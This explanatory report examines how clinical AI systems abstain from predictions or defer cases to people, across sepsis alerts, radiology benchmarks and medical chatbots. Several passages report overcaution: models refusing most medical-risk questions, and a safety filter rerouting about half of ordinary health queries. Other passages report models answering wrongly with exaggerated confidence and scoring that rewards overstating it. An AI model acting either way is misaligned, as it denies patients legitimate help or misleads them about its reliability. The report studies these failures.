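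Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, developed and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients. At a hospital whose data they hadn't used for training, it produced 85.5% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network in intensive care and 77.9% fewer in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, that would mean about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

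However, the share of alarms that were correct barely improved, from 23.0% with the simpler network to 24.3% with COMPOSER in intensive care. If both models detected sepsis equally often, removing 85% of the false alarms should have raised this share much more. The two measures may count alarms differently, so nurses might notice a reduction smaller than 85%. The models also handled missing data differently, so some of the improvement may not come from withholding predictions.

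Shashikumar and colleagues checked whether their sepsis prediction model, COMPOSER, missed cases of sepsis. It withheld about 20% of its predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. It raised at least one timely alarm for more than 90% of patients with sepsis in every group they tested. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their relevant predictions withheld. These results come from past records, so they can't show how staff would respond when COMPOSER labels a case indeterminate instead of giving a prediction. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one.

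Two emergency departments in San Diego started using COMPOSER in December 2022. Nurses received an alert when a patient's risk score was above the threshold, so COMPOSER apparently sent no alert when its result was indeterminate, which means it abstained without deferring the case to a nurse.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the model's launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. Nurses saw an average of 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and closed only 5.9% without responding. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%, compared with an expected 11.4%.

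That difference of 1.9 percentage points depends heavily on the expected mortality. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical estimate that mortality would have risen without COMPOSER. The estimate allowed for season, age and how ill the patients were, but the study had no group of patients treated without COMPOSER at the same time. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

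Boussina and colleagues didn't assess patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need. They also didn't compare COMPOSER with a version that never withheld predictions. The study suggests that a sepsis alert with few interruptions can help patients, but it can't show that withholding predictions was the reason.

A later version of COMPOSER provides better evidence for filtering alerts by context. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model that checks the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and similar conditions when COMPOSER's score is near the threshold. In these cases, the system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores well above the threshold still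 trigger an alarm automatically.

| 754 emergency visits, May to June 2024 | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sepsis cases detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per hour for 20 patients | 0.68 | 0.17 |

False sepsis alarms fell by three-quarters with no loss of detection, because the system used more evidence about the uncertain cases. In an earlier set of patients, detection fell from 72.9% to 72.1%. Only 139 of the 754 visits involved sepsis, too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points. The results also come from one health system and don't include patient outcomes. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some of the remaining false alarms may have been useful.

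### Raising the threshold

An operator can also reduce alerts by requiring a more abnormal reading before the system raises one. Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025), in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, calculated how this would affect alerts triggered by a single high reading in a Rotterdam hospital's home blood pressure monitoring programme. The programme had 174 users, and nurses dealt with the alerts that software couldn't process automatically.

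| | Diastolic pressure | Systolic pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in alert threshold (mmHg) | 105 to 110 | 170 to 180 |
| Alerts in the year | 1,023 | 873 |
| Alerts removed | 481 (47%) | 471 (54%) |
| Alerts that had led to clinical action | 297 | 253 |
| Alerts that would still lead to clinical action | about 179 | about 129 |

The last row is calculated from the published percentages. The share of alerts that lead to action would rise from 29% to 33% for diastolic pressure and from 29% to 32% for systolic, which van Steenkiste and colleagues describe as "small increases in required clinical actions of 4% and 3%". The number of alerts that led to action would fall, from 550 to about 308, because the total number of alerts would fall by half.

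About 240 alerts that had led a nurse to call or message a patient would no longer appear. The published time savings match this figure, although the counts printed beside the percentages could be read as a loss of 310. Nurses would save nearly 6,000 minutes a year, assuming ten minutes for a clinical action and five for an administrative one. About 2,400 of those minutes would come from calls and messages they no longer made.

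This is loosening, because no new evidence shows that the ignored readings were harmless. The figure of 240 may overstate the loss. Only about a third of all clinical actions in the programme changed a patient's treatment, and a separate alert for repeated high readings would still catch some of the same patients, though the study didn't calculate how many. The study reports no emergency admissions or major cardiovascular events since the programme began, but the original thresholds were in use then, so this doesn't show that the higher ones are safe.

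The researchers also tried a more selective approach, in which staff individually reviewed the 25 users who had triggered 61% of the single-reading alerts that nurses handled. Three of them needed better instructions for taking measurements, and seven left the programme for ordinary care. For another three, doctors had a medical reason to accept unusual readings, such as a patient being unable to tolerate blood-pressure drugs. Changing the thresholds for just those three people, after a doctor had considered what the readings meant for each of them, would remove 265 alerts a year.

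## Do language models abstain in the right cases?

The Rotterdam hospital can raise a blood-pressure threshold from 105 to 110 and calculate beforehand how many alerts this will remove. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no equivalent setting. They abstain by producing text such as "I don't know". Developers influence how often that happens through training and instructions, but they can't directly choose the level of risk at which abstention begins.

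Models also abstain for different reasons. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), examines abstention in terms of the query, the model and human values. For example, a question may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer might cause harm. *When silence is safer*, a review of healthcare studies, similarly separates abstention because of uncertainty from abstention for safety. The same model can abstain too rarely when it is uncertain and too often for safety, so an operator can learn little from its overall abstention rate.

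### Measures of confidence that disagree

An operator who wants to set a threshold for a language model first has to choose a measure of confidence.

| Measure | How it works | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word probabilities | The model computes a probability for each possible next word, such as "A" or "B" in a multiple-choice question | In free text, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability of a single diagnosis |
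| Stated confidence | The prompt asks for a percentage or a rating | The rating is itself generated text and may not track accuracy |
| Repeated answers | The operator asks the same question several times and counts how many answers agree | A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time |
| Trained or prompted abstention | Developers train the model to produce "I don't know", or the prompt offers it as an option | The operator has no number to adjust |

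Some companies also don't release their models' word probabilities. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*.

Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" in nine of ten attempts, states 70% confidence when asked, and picks "I don't know" if the prompt offers that option. With a threshold of 80% confidence, a system would accept the diagnosis if it measured confidence by how often the model repeats the answer, but withhold it if it used the stated confidence. The operator can only find out which measure to trust by checking each one against cases with known diagnoses.

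Models differ in whether they abstain when they should. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave models a blank image, an unrelated photograph or no image in place of a mammogram. The right response was "none of the above". When asked to rate how suspicious the mammogram looked, Qwen and InternVL chose that response 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu chose it for the unrelated photograph but not for the blank or missing image, and MedGemma hardly ever chose it.

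Qwen's stated confidence in "none of the above" was always close to 100, while InternVL's was about zero when there was no image. An operator who accepted only confident abstentions would have kept Qwen's abstentions and discarded InternVL's, although both models were right to abstain.

Stated confidence may also be unreliable for unfamiliar patients. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that his team had seen models give the same numeric confidence for patients unlike any in their training as for textbook cases. This is an observation, not a measured rate, but a score with this fault would not flag unfamiliar cases, and unfamiliarity is one of the two main reasons for a model to abstain.

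### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most medical benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the model has only a 1% chance of being right.

A benchmark can change this by taking away k points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × k

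Abstaining still earns zero, so answering pays only when this is positive, which means when p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, the benchmark sets k / (1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. The penalty rises to 9 points for a threshold of 90% and 99 points for a threshold of 99%.

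In the service with 1,000 cases a day, the penalty changes which policy scores best. The system is right on 60% of low-band cases, 90% of middle-band cases and 99% of high-band cases.

| System abstains on | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 19 (t = 0.95) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 933 | 67 | **933** | 732 | −340 |
| Low band | 873 | 27 | 873 | **792** | 360 |
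| Low and middle bands | 693 | 7 | 693 | 672 | **560** |

This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses one point and an error loses 1 + k. With a penalty of 3, the benchmark rewards the same behaviour as a hospital where an error is as bad as four reviews and reviewers never make mistakes. It scores every abstention as zero, whether or not a reviewer would have done better with the case.

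The penalty helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 80% confident but right 60% of the time will keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The prompt also has to state the penalty, or developers have to train the model with it. Otherwise, the penalty can affect how models rank but not when they answer.

### RadLE 2.0

RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), a benchmark developed by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India and released in July 2026, scores models partly in this way. The lab ran 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Models had to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know".

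A right answer at high confidence earns ten points, a wrong one at high confidence loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum across all cases is 2,000. The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model scored 758. Wrong answers cancelled some of the radiologists' points, so their score doesn't mean that they got half of the cases right.

A different model led on each of the benchmark's three indices:

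| Index | What it measures | Leading model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence-weighted | Points for right answers minus points for wrong ones | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Accuracy | Share of all 200 cases with the right diagnosis | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| Handover readiness | Reliability of the model's own answers, its coverage, and how well it hands over uncertain cases | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

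Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists, but it wasn't the best at handing over cases. Handing over well is a separate ability from diagnosing correctly. It depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination), and on whether the model abstains when its confidence is low.

Two imaginary models, each answering with full confidence or not at all, show how the rankings can reverse.

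| 200 cases | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 110 | 96 |
| Wrong | 80 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 74 |
| Accuracy on all cases | 55% | 48% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 58% | 76% |
| Confidence-weighted score | 300 | 660 |

If a radiologist then got half of the handed-over cases right, the team would make 115 correct diagnoses with Model A and 133 with Model B. Something like this probably happened in RadLE 2.0, because the lab reports that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine abstained too rarely. Many attempted almost every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

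The handover index includes coverage, so a model can't rank first by handing over every case. But the ranking depends on how much weight coverage gets, and a hospital with plenty of radiologists might want to give it less weight than one with very few.

The confidence-weighted score sets a low standard of evidence for a diagnosis. Equal gains and losses amount to a penalty of 1, so t is 0.5, and a model gains points on average from any diagnosis that is more likely right than wrong. If gains and losses are also equal at the lower confidence ratings, the score encourages models to exaggerate their confidence. A model with a 55% chance of being right would gain an average of one point by staking ten but only half a point by staking five. To reward honest ratings, the score would have to increase losses faster than gains as the rating rises.

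The first version of the benchmark measured accuracy on difficult cases. In September 2025, radiologists got 83% right and the best model about 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Google's model got a little over half right, compared with 45% for trainees. Accuracy has risen so fast that comparisons with radiologists soon go out of date. It also becomes more important to know which cases a model still gets wrong. When a model nearly matches radiologists overall, they have fewer errors to correct, so a handover policy that picks cases badly will waste most of their time.

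RadLE 2.0 uses prepared cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The lab has announced a full scientific paper.

### Exam questions with the key fact removed

Machcha and colleagues tested abstention on MedAbstain, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from two collections, one based on US medical licensing exams. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which a language model had removed details needed for the answer, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets.

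Adding the option to abstain generally raised the models' uncertainty much more than removing details did. If the models abstained in the right cases, they should have responded mainly to the missing details. Part of the option's effect may be automatic, since it gives the prediction set one more answer to include. Larger models didn't consistently abstain better, and neither worked examples nor instructions to reason step by step made much difference.

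Human annotators also checked a sample of the questions with details missing and judged abstention appropriate for 77.6% of them. The annotators agreed with 71.4% of the model's abstentions, but the model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where they judged it appropriate. The following counts match these percentages, although a larger sample in the same proportions would also fit.

| | Abstention appropriate | Abstention not appropriate |
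| --- | --- | --- |
| Model abstained | 5 | 2 |
| Model answered | 33 | 9 |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to abstain when it should but rarely abstains unnecessarily. The first claim is clearly right, but the second is doubtful, because a model that abstained at random would have agreed with the annotators about 77.6% of the time, slightly more often than this one did. On these counts, the model abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it and 18% of those that didn't. With only seven abstentions, that difference isn't meaningful, but the counts provide no evidence that the model distinguished between the two groups.

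*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test, MedQAbstain. The researchers removed the right answer from exam questions, added the option "I abstain", and described abstention as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the possible answers.

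When a question is visible and its right answer is missing, a model might reasonably pick the closest remaining option, as students do when they suspect a misprint. Hiding the question removes this reason for answering, because no option is then closer to correct than another. But abstaining is always correct on a question with no right answer, so a model that abstained on everything would get a perfect score. Such questions can therefore reveal under-abstention but not over-abstention.

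Results on general benchmarks are similar. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, found that reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before an answer, fail on unanswerable questions. Similarly, Machcha and colleagues found that switching on the "thinking mode" of Qwen models slightly reduced abstention on both sets of exam questions. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* summarizes the results of AbstentionBench and MedAbstain as showing that an explicit option to abstain helped and that larger models brought little improvement.

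The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false answers, largely because the model declines more questions. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but gives more false answers with confidence. Abstention therefore seems to depend heavily on what developers train for, and it doesn't automatically improve as models gain knowledge.

### Too much caution

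*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* reports how often four models abstained when asked to put a number on words for medical risk, such as "common". Each model received 800 prepared prompts. Two abstained on about 93% of them, the third on 76% and the fourth on 31%. Anxious wording in a prompt multiplied the odds of abstention by 4.6, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.3.

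More abstention for severe conditions makes sense because errors do more harm there, so Chow's rule sets a lower threshold for abstaining. The effect of anxious wording is harder to defend. "Common" means the same whether or not the patient is frightened, so the wording gives no reason to think the model's answer is less accurate, although a worried patient may well benefit from talking to a person.

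Models that abstained often still gave some bad answers. European Commission guidance uses "common" for side effects that occur in at most 10% of patients. One of the models that abstained on 93% of prompts estimated the frequency at 65.5% on average when it did answer. Ordinary people also tend to overestimate what the word means, so the model may have reflected everyday usage, but a patient reading a drug leaflet needs the official meaning.

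Safety filters can cause a different kind of over-deferral. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that passed requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. During the four days when Fable 5 was available, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026) gave it 500 health questions from a public benchmark of consumer searches. The filter rerouted 243 of them (48.6%) and cut off another 21 answers partway through.

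Rerouting is neither refusal nor deferral. Opus 4.8 may have answered the rerouted questions well, though Adiniaev and colleagues didn't record whether it did, and no person received them. Anthropic had said the filter was deliberately conservative and affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers every use of the model, most of which has nothing to do with medicine.

The filter apparently reacted more to vocabulary than to the risk of a harmful answer. It rerouted 27 of 30 questions containing "cancer" and 21 of 22 containing "survive". It sent "How common is breast cancer in men?" to the older model but let Fable 5 answer "How can you tell if a breast lump is cancerous?", even though a wrong answer to the second question seems far more likely to harm someone. It rerouted only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment, compared with about half of the requests for a definition.

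Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the same 500 questions, but only 25 of those were among the 243 that Anthropic's filter rerouted. If both systems had been detecting the same real danger, the overlap should have been much larger. However, Adiniaev and colleagues did not have independent experts judge which questions were harmless, and they entered each question only once.

### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

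Adiniaev and colleagues note that researchers auditing medical language models have focused on overly permissive answers and rarely measured overly cautious ones. This gap matters for chatbots that advise people on how urgently to seek care, because a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital will miss no emergencies.

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 20 of them have an emergency.

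| | Cautious chatbot | Bolder chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 5 |
| Other people sent to hospital | 300 of 980 | 50 of 980 |

On a test made up entirely of emergencies, the cautious chatbot would score 95% against the other's 75% and look plainly better. It catches four more emergencies but also causes 250 more needless trips to hospital, or about 63 for each extra emergency caught. Many people would accept that many needless trips to catch a heart attack. But about 16 of every 17 people it sends to hospital have no emergency. If users learn this, some may begin to ignore its referrals, as clinicians do with drug warnings, and one of them could have a real emergency.

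A model can also appear to have good judgement simply because it refuses often. Adiniaev and colleagues cite a benchmark of medical misinformation on which one model never accepted a false claim, because it refused to answer almost everything. In another study they cite, one model declined 102 of 250 neurosurgery exam questions that included images, while a second model attempted all 250. Judging which model chose better would require knowing how accurate their answers were and estimating how accurate the first model would have been on the questions it declined. It might have been able to answer some of those questions if it had asked for one more detail.

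Research on real use has mostly examined models that give advice. *RESPECT*, a paper on a chatbot for informed consent, cites work by Bean and colleagues in which models did well on medical tasks by themselves but didn't improve outcomes for members of the public who used them. Agweyu and colleagues' trial of AI Consult followed real patients, but clinicians made every decision and the model only commented.

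All the abstention results above come from prepared questions, so they can't show what a person does after a chatbot declines to help. Adiniaev and colleagues suggest that someone whose chatbot stops halfway through an answer might turn to a worse source, see a clinician or give up. The abstention becomes a deferral only if the person sees a clinician.

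## How can deferrals be fewer or more useful without a lower standard of evidence?

An operator can reduce deferrals by lowering the standard of evidence or by gathering more information about each case. With better information, some cases that looked risky turn out to be safe, and the system can answer those at the same threshold.

### A better score at the same threshold

In the service with 1,000 cases a day, one more laboratory value could split the 200 middle cases into 150 with a 2% risk of error and 50 with a 34% risk. If the threshold stays at 5%, the errors change as follows.

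| Cases | Decided before by | Errors before | Decided after by | Errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High band (700) | System | 7 | System | 7 |
| Safer middle cases (150) | Reviewers | 7.5 | System | 3 |
| Riskier middle cases (50) | Reviewers | 2.5 | Reviewers | 2.5 |
| Low band (100) | Reviewers | 5 | Reviewers | 5 |
| Total | 300 reviews | 22 | 150 reviews | 17.5 |

Errors fall as well as reviews, because reviewers are wrong on 5% of the safer cases and the system on only 2%.

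But getting the laboratory value takes effort. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, using the value reduces the combined daily burden of errors and reviews from the equivalent of 740 reviews to 500, so it is worth getting if it takes no more effort than 1.2 reviews per middle case. Looking up a result already in the patient's record is well within that limit, but a new scan probably isn't.

A better score doesn't always reduce deferrals. If the new value split the band into 100 cases at 8% and 100 at 12%, the system would still defer all 200. The improvement also has to be real. If the new score assigned a 2% risk to 150 cases that were no safer than the rest, the system would get 15 of them wrong and the daily total would be 29.5 errors. Reviews would fall by half whether or not the improvement was real, so measuring the workload isn't a way to check it.

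Strong and colleagues tested language models that judged whether a spinal MRI report described stenosis, a narrowing that can press on nerves, at each of six levels of the spine. To decide which cases to defer, they used a probability taken either from the model's text or from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For a model they had tuned for the task, accuracy on the cases it kept, averaged over all rates of deferral, was 98.8% with the stated probability and 99.7% with the internal one, which removed most of the errors. Some of the gain came from better answers rather than a better choice of cases to defer, and about 95% of the right answers were "no", which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide.

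Consistency is another possible score, though it measures something about the model and adds no new fact about the patient. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, it was the strongest of the confidence signals tested, and accepting only consistent diagnoses raised accuracy but reduced coverage. Physicians who reviewed the remaining errors found some consistent but wrong diagnoses, in which the model had chosen a familiar syndrome and overlooked the finding that should have changed the diagnosis.

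Both tests used stored records. The later version of COMPOSER, which used the clinical notes when a sepsis score was near the threshold, is closer to real use, but its evaluation didn't include patient outcomes.

### Asking for the missing fact

A system may be unsure because it lacks a fact that somebody could easily supply, or because the case needs a clinician however much information is available. A system that can only answer or abstain treats both situations the same way. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave language models the third option of asking.

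The experiment used 50 synthetic patients, each shown to the model with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the recorded evidence, for a total of 200 states. The model saw the patient's age, sex, some answers about symptoms and history, and a list of possible diagnoses, but had no hint of how much evidence was still hidden. It could choose a diagnosis, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. If it asked, it saw a list of the unrevealed questions, picked one, and received the answer from the patient's record. It then had to choose a diagnosis or defer.

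| First action in the 200 states | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT 5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | 18.5% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Ask | 65.0% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Defer | 16.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |

The models disagreed in 137 of the 200 states, including 37 of the 50 where they had all the evidence. Yang and Wu set GPT's reasoning effort to none but did not fix a reasoning setting for the other two models, so some of the disagreement may come from the settings. In a hospital, the number of cases clinicians receive could likewise depend as much on the model and its settings as on the patients.

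Yang and Wu then tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In each of the 105 states where Qwen asked while there was still a fact to reveal, they compared the fact it chose with one picked at random from the same list. The figure of 105 is calculated from the published percentages.

| Result after one more fact | Fact chosen by Qwen | Fact chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
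| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 20 |
| Deferred | 34 | 45 |

When Qwen chose the fact itself, it deferred 11 fewer cases than when the fact was picked at random, with six more right diagnoses and five more wrong ones. Since nearly half of the extra decisions were wrong, the change is hard to distinguish from accepting weaker evidence. The numbers are also small, and the fall in deferrals was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052), while the rise in right diagnoses could easily be chance (p = 0.26). In 24 of the 105 pairs, the random pick was the same fact Qwen had chosen. In the other 81, Qwen's choice led to a better result 16 times and a worse one 16 times, counting a deferral as better than a wrong diagnosis and worse than a right one.

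Qwen also went through the same 200 states with only two options, to decide or to abstain.

| 200 states | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked with nothing left to reveal | not possible | 25 |

The third option turned 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses into right ones or deferrals. It also lost 43 of the 105 right diagnoses and gained only 16 new ones. The p-value for the change in wrong diagnoses (0.864) fits only one pattern, in which 18 wrong diagnoses disappeared and 16 new ones appeared.

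Qwen answered fewer cases and was less accurate on them, at 72% against 77%. If a clinician had to take over whenever Qwen asked a question that nobody could answer, people would have received 92 of the 200 cases instead of 63.

In the 50 states where Qwen had all the evidence, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but it avoided many errors by not answering. In 25 of those states, it requested more information when there was none. In the other 150 states, where a question could reveal a new fact, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28.

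Qwen made most of its errors after asking a question. It was right on 32 of the 37 diagnoses it made immediately (86%) and 46 of the 71 it made after asking (65%). The cases it asked about were presumably harder, but one more answer often led it to make a diagnosis that still wasn't likely to be right. A system that asks questions therefore needs to apply its threshold again after the answer and defer if the risk is still too high.

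No clinicians took part in this study. The synthetic records give each patient's correct diagnosis but not the correct action, so Yang and Wu can't say which questions or deferrals were appropriate. They also allowed only one question. A system that could ask several might do better, but on MediQ, an earlier benchmark they cite, simply prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

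#### BODHI

It is easy to get a model to ask more questions. *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026) describes BODHI, a prompting framework from an MIT-led group. According to The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*, the model estimates its uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs in a first pass. In a second, it writes its reply under rules that depend on its confidence and the complexity of the case. It may proceed if it is confident and the case is simple, but should recommend a human expert if it is not confident and the case is complex.

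The researchers tested BODHI five times on 200 scenarios from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations with scoring criteria written by experts.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies with a clarifying question | 7.8% to 97.3% | 0% to 73.5% |
| Overall quality score | 2.5% to 19.1% | 0% to 2.2% |
| Communication quality | down about 12 points | down about 12 points |

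The final scores are still low. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) reports that a medical assistant that looks up sources scored 51% on the full set of 1,000 difficult conversations, though the assistant's own developers ran that test. BODHI's gains may be smaller with a stronger model, which has less room to improve.

A model that asks a question in 97% of its replies is also hardly selective. Asking that often may be right for hard scenarios with missing details, and the *BODHI Framework* project page argues that models should nearly always ask on this benchmark. But a test of only hard scenarios can't show whether a model asks needless questions in easier ones. The scores also rate only the replies, not what happened after someone answered the questions. In March 2026, MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* reported that the team was still working on introducing BODHI to clinicians,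 so its effect on their decisions and workload is unknown.

### Deferring with guidance

A system can also hand over a case with notes to help the reviewer decide it. Strong and colleagues' system does this for the reports on which its probability of stenosis is closest to 50%. The notes give the main reason to think that stenosis is present, the main reason to think it isn't, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report described a narrowed opening that was compressing a nerve but never used the word "stenosis". The notes included both facts and gave a probability of 60%.

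Strong and colleagues tested the guidance on 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spinal specialists. The researchers first read about the model's past performance and saw examples of its right and wrong answers. Each then judged the 30 cases for which the model's predictions were least certain, roughly 5% of the test set. They answered each case before seeing any guidance, and moved on if their answer matched the model's. If it didn't, they saw the guidance and could change their answer.

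Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answer also depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't just following it. This is more encouraging than Bondi and colleagues' finding that showing people the model's bare prediction on deferred photographs lowered their accuracy.

However, the pilot can't show that the reasons helped. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, so telling participants that the model disagreed revealed its answer. They also got a second look at the case. A fair test would need another group who learned of the disagreement and could change their answer but saw no reasons.

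Strong and colleagues warn that guidance could also anchor reviewers, pulling their judgement towards an early suggestion. In the pilot, participants had some protection because they had to commit to an answer before they saw any guidance. But this meant doing the whole job first, so any benefit was in accuracy, not time. If a hospital displays the guidance as soon as the case opens, reviewers may work faster, but the pilot doesn't show that they would be as accurate.

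The effect of anchoring depends on how accurate the reviewers are. In the low band of the 1,000-case service, reviewers working alone make three mistakes on the 60 cases the system would get right, and correct 38 of the 40 it would get wrong. Suppose guidance makes them switch to the system's answer in one in ten of the cases where they disagree with it, regardless of who is right. On average, switching would fix 0.3 mistakes and cause 3.8, so their total would rise from 5 to 8.5. Guidance that sways people equally whether it is right or wrong helps only those who are less accurate than the system. The pilot's participants could tell good guidance from bad to some extent, but as non-specialists they also had more mistakes to fix than a spinal surgeon would.

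The model's instructions increase the risk. *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, prints the prompt, which forbids a probability of 50% and requires a definite answer even to an unanswerable question. A reviewer would therefore see the model favour one answer even when nothing in the report supported it. It would be safer for the model to give the two reasons without a conclusion.

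Clinicians may also find it harder to reject guidance than the pilot's participants did, because researchers answering a questionnaire don't have to justify their decision to override or risk harming a patient. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious when the doctor thinks it is harmless. Accepting the flag may lead to needless treatment. To override it, the doctor has to write a justification and reassure the patient, who suffers if the tool is right.

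### A shortlist instead of a single answer

A system that can't choose between two diagnoses may still rule out eight others. Conformal prediction can produce a shortlist that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. The reviewer still has to decide the case, so a shortlist doesn't reduce the number of deferrals, but it might help the reviewer decide more quickly or accurately.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested shortlists in a preregistered randomised trial with members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs taken from awkward angles, the emotion in online comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. They could always choose an answer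 that wasn't on the list.

| Task | Possible answers | Model's first choice right | Right answer in top three | Right answer in conformal set | Average size of conformal set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the model's top three answers in all three tasks, even though the sets were slightly less likely to contain the right answer. The length of the list apparently helped them judge how much to trust it. But lists didn't always make people faster than working without help, so a hospital shouldn't assume that shortlists will save its reviewers time.

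Other experiments suggest the benefit depends on the case. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that on easy images people did no better with conformal sets than with the model's top answer or a fixed-length list, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. This is promising for deferral, since unfamiliar cases are among those a system should hand over. But a well-made set gets longer as the model becomes less certain. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people were more likely to be right with smaller sets, so a shortlist may help least on the cases that most need a reviewer.

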